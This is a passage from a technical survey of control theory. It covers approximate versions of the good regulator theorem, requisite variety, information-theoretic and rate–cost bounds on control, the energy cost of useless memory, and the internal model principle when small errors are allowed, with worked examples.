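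Wentworth's proof assumes exact optimality, but its second half has a simple near-optimal version, which is again original working. Suppose the regulator's memory treats two observations identically. The regulator must then respond to both in the same way, even in a decision where they require different actions. Let a be the probability of the rarer observation and b the probability that this decision comes up. Suppose also that, in that decision, every available action is at least m worse than the best one after at least one of the two observations. The regulator's average regret is then at least a·b·m. If its regret is below that product, its memory must distinguish the two observations.

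In the exact theorem, a single decision that separates two beliefs is enough, however rarely it arises. When some regret is allowed, how often the decision arises also matters. For an observation with probability 0.05, a decision that arises one time in ten and a shortfall of 0.2, the regret threshold is 0.001. If the decision arose one time in 10,000, the threshold would be 0.000001.

A controller loses little by treating two slightly different beliefs as the same. Suppose it receives a frost forecast in the evening and stores a note of it. In the morning it learns the price of a precaution that would prevent all frost damage. The price is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full cost of the damage, which we set to 1. The precaution is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of frost is above the price. If the controller stores the same note for forecasts of 25% and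 35%, which are equally common, its best policy is to treat both as 30%. After a 35% forecast, it then wrongly declines the precaution when the price is between 0.30 and 0.35, and the average loss is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. The average loss after a 25% forecast is the same.

Merging two equally common forecasts that differ by d adds d²/8 to the average loss on the days when either occurs. If the permitted increase, or regret, on those days is r, the controller can merge forecasts up to √(8r) apart. As with the linear-quadratic regulator, reducing the regret by a factor of 100 makes the recovered quantity only 10 times more precise.

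A near-optimal regulator may therefore store only a blurred version of its beliefs, and the blurring can be greatest for rare observations. The next section covers how many bits a controller needs to reach a given level of performance, and a later section covers bounds on aliasing, which occurs when an agent's memory merges different histories.

### Later versions

Harwood generalises the original theorem to regulators that see only part of the system and to outcomes that are partly random. Wentworth had proved a version for such regulators using expected utility but was unsure whether it held for minimal entropy. Entropy is harder to handle because an action's effect on it depends on what the regulator does after other observations, whereas expected utility can be maximised separately for each observation.

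*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers outcomes that are not perfectly steady by using the concavity of entropy. If the regulator chooses at random between two actions after some observation, the overall outcome distribution is a mixture of the two that would result from always taking one action or the other. Unless those two distributions are the same, the mixture has higher entropy than at least one of them. A regulator that minimizes outcome entropy without needless randomness therefore takes one action after each observation, and the same action after any two observations that lead to the same beliefs about the system. Harwood's proof does not need Conant and Ashby's assumption that the best outcome distribution is unique.

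Harwood's theorem applies only when the outcome's entropy is exactly minimal, but the inequality behind its proof holds at any level of performance. If always taking one action would give an entropy lower by c than always taking the other, then taking the worse action with probability w raises the entropy by at least wc compared with always taking the better one. When noise makes the two actions lead to nearly the same outcome distribution, c is small and the regulator's choice between them has little effect on entropy. Harwood also notes that the theorem describes the regulator's behaviour and not its internal structure. A constant regulator can still qualify.

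*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the minimal-entropy criterion with a set of acceptable situations. For a thermostat, these might be all situations where the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent interacts with its environment step by step. Its internal state determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one collection of acceptable joint agent–environment states that the system never leaves once inside.

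Their theorem shows that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it in the collection, and treats this list as what the agent believes possible. As the agent acts and receives sensor readings, the lists change as a reasoner's beliefs would, although the reasoner may forget some information. The beliefs always imply that the goal is currently met. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or simple, or to see the whole environment. But the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its list never changes. They also stress that the beliefs depend on the observer's choices as well as on the agent.

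This theorem can apply even when the temperature varies anywhere between 19 °C and 25 °C, as long as some starting points never lead outside that range. If every starting point eventually leads to a temperature outside it, even once in a million steps, no suitable collection exists and the theorem does not apply. Virgo and colleagues prove the result only for deterministic systems and say that extending it to random ones is not obvious.

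A small change to their proof covers deterministic agents that eventually fail. Let S(T) be the set of joint states from which the system stays acceptable for at least the next T steps. If the system is in S(T) now, it will be in S(T − 1) one step later. The observer can therefore attribute consistent beliefs to the agent for T steps by using these sets in turn. The beliefs become less specific over time, and after T steps the agent believes only that the goal is met now.

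*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) does not assume that the regulator is optimal. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The gap Δ is the output's complexity with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model if knowing its program shortens the description of the world, and M is the number of bits saved.

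Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, with each extra bit halving it, and then asks how probable a particular world–regulator pair is, given the observed output. The theorem bounds this probability by

C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the pair. A pair that shares few bits therefore becomes exponentially less probable as the gap grows. A regulator that achieves a gap of 900 bits when 950 were possible still gets a bound almost as strong in practice, because 2^(−900) is already negligible. The conclusion strengthens as regulation improves, whereas the conclusions of the earlier theorems appear only at perfect performance. Ruffini's example is a simple on/off thermostat, whose room temperature keeps cycling within a narrow band. Such a thermostat lacks the integrator that the internal model principle requires for zero error, but it can still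 have a positive gap.

But the bound applies only to individual pairs. Ruffini also concludes that the total probability of all pairs whose M falls at least k bits short of Δ is at most a constant times 2^(−k), and the journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), repeats this. The claim does not follow from the bound, because there may be very many such pairs.

Suppose a world emits only zeros when it receives a constant signal, and otherwise emits a random-looking record of 10,000 bits. A regulator that always sends the signal needs only a very short program, and it cannot share more bits with the world than that program contains, so M is tiny while Δ is close to 10,000. Each such world is extremely improbable, but there are about 2^10,000 of them, one for almost every possible record. Their combined probability does not shrink as the gap grows, so the claim about the total appears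 to fail for worlds like these.

The gap is also hard to measure, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. Ruffini suggests estimating the gap with ordinary compression software, which gives an upper limit on each of the two complexities. The difference between these limits may be larger or smaller than the true gap. Ruffini also advises looking for large gaps across many tasks, which would be a harder test for a regulator that only sends one fixed signal.

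## How much information a controller needs at a given level of performance

Some necessity results give the least information a controller must have about the thing it controls to reach any given level of performance. Information here means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. These results need no separate near-optimal version because they already cover controllers that fall short of the optimum.

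### Requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presents regulation as a game. A disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always makes the same move gets a different outcome for every disturbance. If the table has nine rows and three columns, the regulator can obtain any particular outcome in at most three rows. It therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3, and it would need at least nine moves to get the same outcome every time. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety.

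Ashby also proved a version with probabilities. Let E be the outcome, and suppose that, given the regulator's move, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. This replaces the condition that no column repeats an outcome. Then

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R),

where H(R|D) is the entropy that the regulator's move still has for someone who knows the disturbance. Since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information I(D;R), the law is equivalent to

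I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − H(E).

If a regulator leaves h bits of entropy in the outcome, its moves must contain at least H(D) − h bits of information about the disturbance, where H(D) is the disturbance's entropy. Each extra bit of entropy allowed in the outcome lowers this minimum by one bit.

The heating controller with two settings meets Ashby's condition, because neither setting gives the same result in mild weather and in frost. If frost occurs on one day in 100, the weather has an entropy of 0.081 bits. A controller that keeps the outcome perfectly steady needs 0.081 bits of information about the weather. One that leaves 0.02 bits of entropy in the outcome needs at least 0.061 bits. A controller that is always set to low leaves 0.081 bits of entropy in the outcome and needs no information.

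The third setting, off, breaks the condition because it leaves the house cold in all weather. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, subtracts a further term K from the right-hand side of the law to cover such cases. K is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without any matching action. A companion page, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the example of a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. For a system with a lot of buffering, the law may require no information at all. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good controllers. The inequality is a theorem wherever its condition holds, so the objection concerns how often real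 systems meet the condition.

### Feedback and entropy

A later bound allows for actions that bring different states to the same result. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, considered a system that starts in a random state X and ends in a state X′ after a controller in state C has acted on it. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, as a hand brake does, while a closed-loop controller's action depends on X. Let ΔH be the drop in the system's entropy from X to X′. Then

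ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest drop that any open-loop action can achieve. A controller that lowers the entropy by more than the best open-loop action must have at least the difference in information about the state.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, contains a short proof. A controller in state c applies one fixed action to a system whose state has the distribution of X given c. That action lowers the entropy by at most ΔH_open, so averaging over c gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Knowing C cannot increase the average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). The bound follows because H(X) − H(X|C) = I(X;C).

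The longer paper specifies that ΔH_open is the largest drop from any starting distribution, which can exceed the largest drop from the actual one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in each of states 1 to 4. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. Another sends 3 and 4 to state 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. Without information about the state, either action lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that learns only whether the state is in the first pair or the second has 1 bit of information and can always bring the system to state 1, a drop of 2 bits. Using the 0.5-bit drop from the actual distribution would therefore give a limit that is too low, 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits. If the system instead starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, the first action lowers the entropy by 1 bit, so ΔH_open is 1 bit and the correct limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

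A controller with information about the state may not reduce entropy by as much as that information allows. Suppose the state is a normally distributed number, and the controller's reading of it has an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the state. If the controller subtracts the whole reading from the state, only the error remains, which has the same variance as the original state, so the entropy does not fall. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance halves and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most that the bound allows.

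Touchette and Lloyd also applied the bound to chaotic systems, where every available action stretches small differences between states. If the action that stretches them least does so by an average factor of 2^λ, the open-loop term is −λ, and the controller must gather at least λ bits at each step to keep the entropy from rising.

Their bound covers a single action and measures success only by entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg broadened the analysis to convex cost functions. For linear systems with a quadratic cost, information theorists have worked out how many bits a controller needs to achieve any given cost.

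### The rate–cost trade-off

Tatikonda, Sahai and Mitter (1999), in *Control of LQG Systems Under Communication Constraints*, studied a linear system whose controller learns about the state through a noisy channel. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, generalised a formula they credit to Tatikonda and colleagues. They define the rate as the directed information from the observations to the actions. At each step, this measures how much the observations so far reveal about the current action beyond what earlier actions revealed. The rate is a lower bound on the capacity of any channel connecting the sensor to a controller that achieves a given control cost.

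In the simplest case, the state is a single number x. The next state is ax + u + v, where a is the growth factor, u is the controller's action and v is fresh normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The cost b is the long-run average of x². Since the controller cannot cancel noise before it arrives, b cannot be less than σ². For any b above this minimum, the least number of bits per step is

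R(b) = log₂|a| + ½ log₂(1 + σ²/(b − σ²)).

A short calculation explains the formula. Suppose the controller's estimate of x has mean-square error D. Setting u to −a times the estimate cancels the predictable part of the next state. This leaves a times the estimation error plus fresh noise, so b = a²D + σ². The controller's uncertainty about the state has variance b before each observation and D = (b − σ²)/a² afterwards. For normal distributions, reducing a variance from b to D takes ½ log₂(b/D) bits, which equals R(b). Kostina and Hassibi's general theorem gives the same expression when the matrices are single numbers and the performance measure does not penalize actions. They also prove a similar lower bound for noise that is not normally distributed.

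The table gives R(b) for σ² = 1 and two growth factors. Without control, the state doubles at each step when a = 2 and halves when a = ½.

| Cost above the minimum | Bits per step, a = 2 | Bits per step, a = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1,000% | 1.07 | 0 |

The formula gives infinity at the minimum cost. An exact theorem would therefore correctly imply that every optimal controller has unlimited information about the state, but this would be badly misleading about almost optimal controllers. In the doubling system, a controller within 1% of the minimum cost needs about 4.3 bits per step. When the excess cost is small, each additional bit per step divides it by about four.

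A controller for the doubling system needs more than 1 bit per step to keep the average x² finite, because uncertainty about the state doubles at every step and the controller must undo the doubling. The halving system's average x² settles at 1.33 without any control, so its controller needs no information if an average a third above the minimum is acceptable.

For systems with many variables, Tatikonda and Mitter showed that the minimum number of bits per step is the sum of log₂ of the growth factors that exceed 1 in size. If a system has 100 independent modes and only one doubles while the rest shrink, the minimum is 1 bit per step. A controller allowed a large but finite cost can ignore the other 99 modes.

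These numbers are averages. Kostina and Hassibi describe a simple scheme that sends the controller a rounded version of the difference between the state and the controller's prediction, with shorter messages for likelier values. In their one-variable example, it stays within about 0.7 bits of the lower limit, and the gap narrows as the cost approaches its minimum. But if the noise is unbounded, a scheme that uses the same finite set of messages at every step cannot keep the cost finite, however many messages it has. Eventually a shock pushes the state so far outside the messages' range that the controller cannot recover. Kostina and Hassibi left open whether fixed-length messages whose meaning adapts over time can come close to the limit.

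The formula changes when actions also have a cost. For the linear-quadratic regulator with all constants equal to 1 and noise of variance 1 at each step, the minimum average cost is about 1.618. The same theorem gives 3.0 bits per step for a cost 1% above that minimum, and 1.4 bits for 10%. For normally distributed noise and several variables, *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) computes the minimum rate numerically. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems over a finite number of steps, with a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds. It leaves the long-run behaviour open.

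### The energy cost of useless memory

A physical system that stores information about its surroundings may also waste energy on the part that has no predictive value. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system that responds to a randomly changing signal. Let I_mem be the information that the system's state carries about the signal's present value, and I_pred the information that the same state carries about the next value. In bits, their inequality is

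W_diss ≥ kT ln 2 · (I_mem − I_pred),

where W_diss is the average work wasted per step, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, keeps its value nine times in ten, and the system copies it perfectly. The copy holds 1 bit about the present and 0.53 bits about the next value, so the system must waste at least 0.47 kT ln 2 per step.

*Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) rederives the inequality and identifies its main assumption, that the system's nonequilibrium free energy falls as it relaxes after each change in the signal. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple models the two sides become equal when the signal changes very slowly. For faster signals the system wastes more energy than the inequality requires, but in these models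 the useless information still accounts for at least a certain fraction of the waste.

The inequality applies at every level of efficiency. A system that wastes w joules per step can hold at most w/(kT ln 2) bits of useless information. At room temperature kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device that wastes a billionth of a joule per step could hold over 300 billion useless bits. The limit therefore matters only for systems that operate close to the thermodynamic minimum, such as some molecular machines.

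*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) concludes that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. This goes further than the inequality, because a system that stores nothing has I_mem = I_pred = 0 and satisfies the inequality with no waste. Efficiency limits useless memory, but only some other requirement, such as keeping a state within bounds, can force the system to store anything.

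### Bits without an organisation

Like the good regulator theorem, these control bounds describe behaviour, because the information in them depends only on the joint probabilities of states and actions.

In the doubling system, a very simple controller can achieve a 1% excess cost at 4.3 bits per step. Its sensor reads the state with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.05, and its action is −1.995 times the reading. The average x² is 1.01, and the rate equals the theoretical minimum. This controller keeps no memory and makes no predictions. A controller that ran a detailed simulation of the system and produced actions with the same probabilities would have the same rate.

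The rate of 4.3 bits also excludes the information about the system's growth factor that was needed to set the gain. The gain of 1.995 works because the state doubles at each step. If the state tripled instead, the same controller would multiply it by about 1.005 per step, and the state would eventually grow without limit, even though the sensor would be as precise as before.

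## The internal model principle when the error is small but not zero

In the doubling system, a controller with a precise sensor and a well-chosen gain can come within 1% of the best cost without keeping any memory. By contrast, under the internal model principle, a controller that completely removes the effect of an outside signal with a lasting pattern, such as a constant push or a steady vibration, must contain the dynamics that generate the signal. If a small error is allowed, the controller needs a minimum gain instead of a model.

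### The linear theorem and its robustness clause

Francis and Wonham's theorem concerns a linear plant, the system under control. The outside signals come from an exosystem, a separate linear system that runs on its own. The controller must keep the loop stable and bring the error to zero, even when the plant's parameters change slightly. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, quote the original wording, which requires a "suitably reduplicated" model of the exosystem inside the feedback loop. "Reduplicated" means one copy for each regulated output, so a controller that holds three room temperatures steady against constant disturbances needs three integrators.

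Suppose a constant disturbance acts on the plant, the controller's only input is the error, and the error has settled at exactly zero. The controller then has zero input, yet it must keep applying the constant action that cancels the disturbance. Different disturbances need different actions, so the controller must be able to hold any constant value without input. Among linear controllers, only those with an integrator can do this, and the integrator is the model of the disturbance. By the same reasoning, a controller that cancels a steady vibration needs an undamped oscillator at the vibration's frequency.

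This argument need not apply to a controller that receives more than the error, unless the plant's parameters may change. Suppose a plant's output y changes at the rate u − y, where u is the controller's action. If u stays constant, y settles at u within a few seconds. A controller that receives a target of 1 can hold u at 1 and reach the target exactly, without a sensor, feedback or an integrator. But if wear changes the plant so that y settles at 1.02u, the output stays 2% too high indefinitely.

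The robustness clause excludes such calibrated corrections. The original plant needs an action of 1 and the worn plant needs about 0.98. With the error at zero, the controller receives the same signals in both cases, so it can produce both actions only if some internal state can settle at different values.

The clause covers changes in the plant, but *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (Humaloja, Kurula and Paunonen, 2017) allows no change in the exosystem's frequencies or in the part of the controller that reproduces them. An integrator therefore gives zero error for a range of plants, but only if it does not leak at all.

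### A minimum gain instead of a model

When a small error may remain, the controller still receives some input and can amplify it into the required action. Let L be the loop gain, the factor by which a signal grows in one trip around the loop through controller and plant. It depends on the signal's frequency and is in general a complex number, because the loop also delays the signal. The remaining error, 1/(1 + K) in the first section's example, is now 1/|1 + L| of the shift that the disturbance would cause without control. If this is to be at most ε, then |1 + L| ≥ 1/ε. Since |1 + L| is never more than 1 + |L|,

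|L| ≥ 1/ε − 1

at the disturbance's frequency. For an error of 1%, this is the gain of 99 from that example, but the bound is a proved converse for every linear controller that acts on the error alone. It is nearly tight, because a loop gain of 1/ε + 1 is always enough if the loop is stable.

The exact theorem covers the limiting case of zero error, which requires infinite loop gain at the disturbance's frequency. A linear loop with finitely many states has infinite gain only at the frequency of an undamped mode.

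The robustness clause also becomes a matter of degree. Suppose the controller receives the target and knows the plant's response to a constant action to within 10%. It can apply the action that is right for the nominal plant and add K times the error. If the true response is g times the nominal one, the remaining error is (1 − g)/(1 + gK) of the target. With K = 10, this is at most 1% for every g between 0.9 and 1.1. Feedback alone would need K = 110 to guarantee the same accuracy. In general, if the plant's response is uncertain by a fraction η, keeping the error within a fraction ε of the target takes a loop gain of roughly η/ε − 1. When η is no larger than ε, open-loop correction is accurate enough without feedback.

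### Three controllers for one plant

Controllers that meet a 1% tolerance can differ widely, even for a plant as simple as 1/(s + 1). The first controller in the table is a pure integrator with a gain of 0.5. The second is the same integrator with a leak, so its stored value would decay by 0.5% per second if the error were zero. The third has no memory and multiplies the present error by 99. The last column gives the size of each controller's response to an error that oscillates at 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 cycles per second.

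| Controller | Loop gain for constant signals | Remaining error | Remaining error if the plant's response halves | Controller gain at 10 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/s | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5/(s + 0.005) | 100 | 0.99% | 1.96% | 0.05 |
| 99 | 99 | 1% | 1.98% | 99 |

For constant disturbances, the leaky integrator and the proportional controller perform almost identically, both before and after the plant changes. But the leaky integrator stores a running total of past errors that takes minutes to fade, while the proportional controller stores nothing. An observer who knew only that the remaining error was 1% could not tell which controller was in use.

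The controllers differ in how they respond to fast signals. If the target jumps from 0 to 1, the proportional controller immediately applies an action of 99, although an action of 1 would hold the output there. A rapid sensor error of 0.01 changes its action by almost 1. A delay of 0.02 seconds makes its loop unstable, whereas both integrators remain stable with a delay of about 2.5 seconds.

### When the leak has to be slow

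Real machines have delays, noisy sensors and limited actuators, which restrict the gain at high frequencies. Under such a restriction, part of the exact theorem holds again. Consider controllers of the form k/(s + a), where a is the leak rate, and suppose the controller's gain at 1 radian per second may not exceed 0.5. An error of at most 1% requires k/a ≥ 99, and the gain limit requires k ≤ 0.5√(1 + a²). Together these give a ≤ 0.00505, so the controller must be an integrator with a leak no faster than about 0.5% per second. For an error of at most 0.1%, the leak can be at most about 0.05% per second.

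If the gain may not exceed M at frequency ω₁, the fastest permitted leak is about Mω₁ε. If we measure distance from a perfect integrator by the leak rate, this bound is a linear stability modulus whose constant grows with M. Without the cap on gain, the leak can be arbitrarily fast. For instance, a = 100 and k = 9,900 satisfy the 1% tolerance, but the stored value fades within a few hundredths of a second. Engineers choose how much high-frequency gain to allow, but in living cells chemistry limits it, and biological integrators leak too.

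This derivation covers only controllers with a single state. A controller with two leaky stages in a row can meet both the 1% tolerance and the cap with leaks of about 7% per second, fourteen times faster. But in this loop, the two stages delay the signal so much that the output oscillates with growing swings. A general theorem would therefore need to assume a limit on how close the loop may come to instability, as well as a cap on the gain.

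### Names for the kinds of regulation

Bin, Bernard and Marconi (2020), in *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*, distinguish several goals. Asymptotic regulation means the error tends to zero. Approximate regulation means the error eventually stays within some bound. Practical regulation means the designer can make this bound as small as desired by tuning the controller. Any of these is robust if it holds despite uncertainty about the plant. Regulation is called adaptive when the controller also learns about an uncertain exosystem.

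A pure integrator achieves robust asymptotic regulation under constant disturbances. An integrator with a fixed leak achieves only approximate regulation. Proportional control achieves practical regulation of the plant 1/(s + 1), because the loop stays stable however large the gain. The internal model principle applies only to asymptotic regulation.

### Nonlinear plants

A linear plant that receives a wave of one frequency settles into a wave of the same frequency, which is why a single oscillator is a sufficient model. In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021) restate the classical result that the standard linear controller still brings the error to zero from every starting point after small changes to the plant, provided the plant stays linear and the exosystem does not change.

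Nonlinear plants create new frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, produces a constant and a wave of twice the frequency. If the plant's nonlinearity is a polynomial of fixed degree, the number of new frequencies is limited, and earlier work cited by Bin, Astolfi and Marconi achieves robust zero error with a linear internal model. For more general smooth changes to the plant, they prove a weaker property: if the loop stays stable and the internal model settles into a suitable repeating motion, the error contains none of the internal model's frequencies. The theorem does not limit the error at other frequencies. It also doesn't show that a controller must contain an oscillator to remove a given frequency, only that including one is enough.

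They also prove that zero error can be impossible. Their example is a plant whose output changes at the rate u + sin t, where u is the controller's action. A controller with one oscillator can remove this disturbance. They then add a small continuous function of the exosystem's state to the disturbance. This function can have any shape, so it can contain any combination of harmonics (waves at whole multiples of the original frequency) with small amplitudes.

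To keep the error at zero, the controller must generate the exact opposite of the new disturbance. A controller with ten states and the exosystem with its two states have twelve starting values in total, which determine every signal they can generate together. A combination of six harmonics and a constant has thirteen adjustable coefficients. A smooth map from twelve numbers cannot cover a thirteen-dimensional region, so there is some small disturbance the controller cannot cancel. Adding states does not help, because the disturbance can include more harmonics. So no controller with smooth equations and finitely many states keeps the error at zero for all small changes of this kind.

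The theorem leaves open whether controllers with jumps or with infinitely many states could succeed. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi point out that building such controllers may require approximations that prevent exact regulation, and conclude that approximate regulation is the right aim for uncertain nonlinear systems.

Their example is much less severe when a small error may remain. A stable linear controller with one oscillator at the original frequency still removes the original disturbance, and the addition causes an error at most proportional to its size. Exact regulation would require an unlimited number of oscillators, much as reaching the exact minimum cost in the rate–cost formula requires unlimited information.

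The evidence for nonlinear plants therefore depends on whether the goal is exact or approximate regulation. For exact regulation, researchers have extended the principle well beyond linear plants. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, list versions for nonlinear, periodic, networked and hybrid systems, the last of which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) cites a further paper by Bin, Astolfi and Marconi; according to its title, robust internal models with a star-shaped attractor are linear. For approximate regulation, the results here construct a controller and bound its error, but they don't establish what other controllers with the same error would look like.

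### Adding harmonics one at a time

Astolfi and colleagues calculate how fast the error shrinks as an internal model grows. Their plant is nonlinear and everything that acts on it repeats with a period T. They assume that if the error were held at zero, the rest of the plant would settle down by itself. Their controller combines ordinary feedback of the error, with gain σ, an integrator, and n oscillators at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to n/T. If σ is large enough and the plant starts within a certain region, the error settles into a repeating pattern e(t) that satisfies

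∫ e(t)² dt ≤ ψ/(n + 1)²

over one period. The constant ψ depends on neither n nor σ. The bound on the typical size of the error is therefore proportional to 1/(n + 1), and going from four oscillators to nine halves it.

The rate arises because the integrator and n oscillators leave only waves of frequency (n + 1)/T or higher in the error. At a given amplitude, higher-frequency waves change faster, so if the error's overall rate of change has a fixed limit, its amplitude must fall at least as fast as 1/(n + 1). The designer can add oscillators without retuning σ or shrinking the region of safe starting points.

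With infinitely many oscillators and an exactly known period, the error goes to zero. Nobody can build this controller, and Astolfi and colleagues note that they can no longer guarantee exponentially fast convergence for it. Its finite versions still give approximations of any desired accuracy.

The oscillators are sufficient but not necessary for keeping the error small. The same theorem bounds the largest error by another constant divided by σ, so high gain can meet any tolerance with one oscillator or none. Astolfi and colleagues object to relying on gain because it amplifies measurement noise. As with the leaky integrator, a limit on gain makes the internal model valuable.

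The simulations compared plain feedback with gains of 2, 10, 20 and 40 against an internal-model controller with σ = 2 and up to four oscillators. Some runs mistuned the oscillators by setting the base frequency 1% or 5% too low, or by multiplying it by the golden ratio, about 1.618. Even the worst-tuned version left a smaller error than plain feedback with the same σ, but extra oscillators stopped helping when the tuning was that poor. Mistuning affects the higher oscillators most, because a mismatch in the base frequency grows in proportion to the harmonic's number. If the base frequency is 1% too low, the fourth oscillator misses its target by 4% of the base frequency.

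### Outputs with infinitely many components

Even with a linear plant, a controller may need infinitely many copies of the exosystem. Humaloja and colleagues consider a vibrating surface whose controller applies forces along part of the edge and tries to make each point there move at a prescribed velocity. The output is a function along the edge, so it has infinitely many independent components. A robust controller with zero error needs one copy of the exosystem for each component, so it must have infinitely many states. Humaloja and colleagues prove this for a broad class of systems with control and measurement at the boundary.

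They then define approximate robust regulation, which requires that, for any δ > 0 the designer chooses, the squared error over one unit of time eventually be at most δ times the squared size of the exosystem's starting state. They construct a controller with finitely many states that achieves this, and test it in a simulation of waves on a ring-shaped surface.

Robustness is weaker here than in the exact theorem. The chosen error bound δ holds only when the plant matches the designer's description. If the plant changes and the loop remains stable, the error is still bounded, but the designer no longer chooses the bound. The necessity proof also covers only zero error. For a given δ, Humaloja and colleagues provide a controller that is good enough, but they do not show how many copies every adequate controller must have.

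### Learning the model during operation

The controller designs so far assume that the engineer knows the frequencies in advance. Bin, Bernard and Marconi let the controller estimate its internal model while it operates. At discrete times, an identification algorithm picks, from a chosen class, the model that best predicts the signals measured so far. The bound on the final error depends on how well this model predicts. If the class contains a correct model, the error goes to zero.

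This quantitative link runs from the quality of the model to performance, like Richens and Everitt's result that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret. In this setting, a small error does not imply a good model. Bin, Bernard and Marconi describe an earlier controller that rapidly estimates the combined effect of everything it does not model and cancels it. It contains no process that can generate the ideal correction by itself, yet raising the estimator's gains makes its error as small as desired. The disadvantages are amplified noise and large swings in the controller's signals at the start.

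### How exactly the model has to match

Sepulchre and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to applying the internal model principle is calibration, meaning that the parameters of the internal model must equal the true ones. An integrator needs no calibration, because a constant signal has no frequency to match. They attribute much of integral control's practical success to this. An oscillator needs the right frequency, and a model of a neuron or a pendulum has several parameters to match. They doubt that a variable environment has a true set of parameters. They also argue that adjusting a controller's parameters while it runs makes it less robust.

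The plant 1/(s + 1) illustrates how closely a controller must be calibrated to keep the error within a given tolerance. Suppose its controller is an undamped oscillator at 1 radian per second, s/(s² + 1). A disturbance at exactly that frequency leaves no error. A disturbance at 1.01 radians per second leaves 2.9% of the error it would cause without control, and one at 1.05 leaves 16%. To keep the error below 1%, the oscillator's frequency must match the disturbance's to within about 0.35%. Multiplying the controller's gain by ten widens this range to about 3.5%. Sepulchre and colleagues describe the same trade-off more generally. A small error requires either small uncertainty or more feedback gain, unless the designer adds further parameters to calibrate.

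They propose event regulation, in which the controller is judged only on discrete events, such as the spikes of a neuron or the moments when a pendulum crosses its lowest point. Many different paths contain the same events, so the requirement on the internal model is weaker.

Sepulchre and colleagues were motivated partly by a 1995 experiment by Mainen and Sejnowski on a single cortical neuron. In 25 trials with the same constant current, the neuron's first few spikes came at similar times, but later spikes drifted apart from trial to trial. When every trial used the same irregular current, the spikes came at almost the same times throughout. Sepulchre and colleagues explain the difference by contraction, the tendency of a system's possible paths to converge under a given input. A shift in the neuron's rhythm persists under the constant current, whereas under the irregular current the neuron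 returns close to rest between triggers and small differences fade.

In one of their simulations, a neuron fires unwanted spikes because another neuron excites it. The controller contains a model of the connection between them and injects an opposing current. If the model's parameters are exact, the current cancels the disturbance at every moment. In the event version, the model's strength, time constant and reversal potential (the voltage at which the connection's current changes direction) are all wrong by some percentage. The voltage then differs from its undisturbed path, but the unwanted spikes still disappear for a range of errors.

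An example shows why the range can be wide. Suppose a disturbance adds 10 units of current, and the neuron fires an unwanted spike only if more than 3 units remain after cancellation. An opposing current of at least 7 units then prevents the spike. If the neuron's wanted spikes survive an excess of up to 4 units in the other direction, the controller can supply anything from 7 to 14 units. Its model can therefore be up to 30% too weak or 40% too strong and still get every event right. Perfect performance on the whole path would instead fix the model's strength exactly.

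Event regulation also changes how the parts of a system should influence one another. Ordinary error feedback, which these authors call diffusive coupling, pushes harder the further apart two signals are, so closer agreement requires stronger coupling all the time. A synapse acts strongly only when the voltages are near the threshold for a spike, so two different neurons can fire together while their voltages follow different paths.

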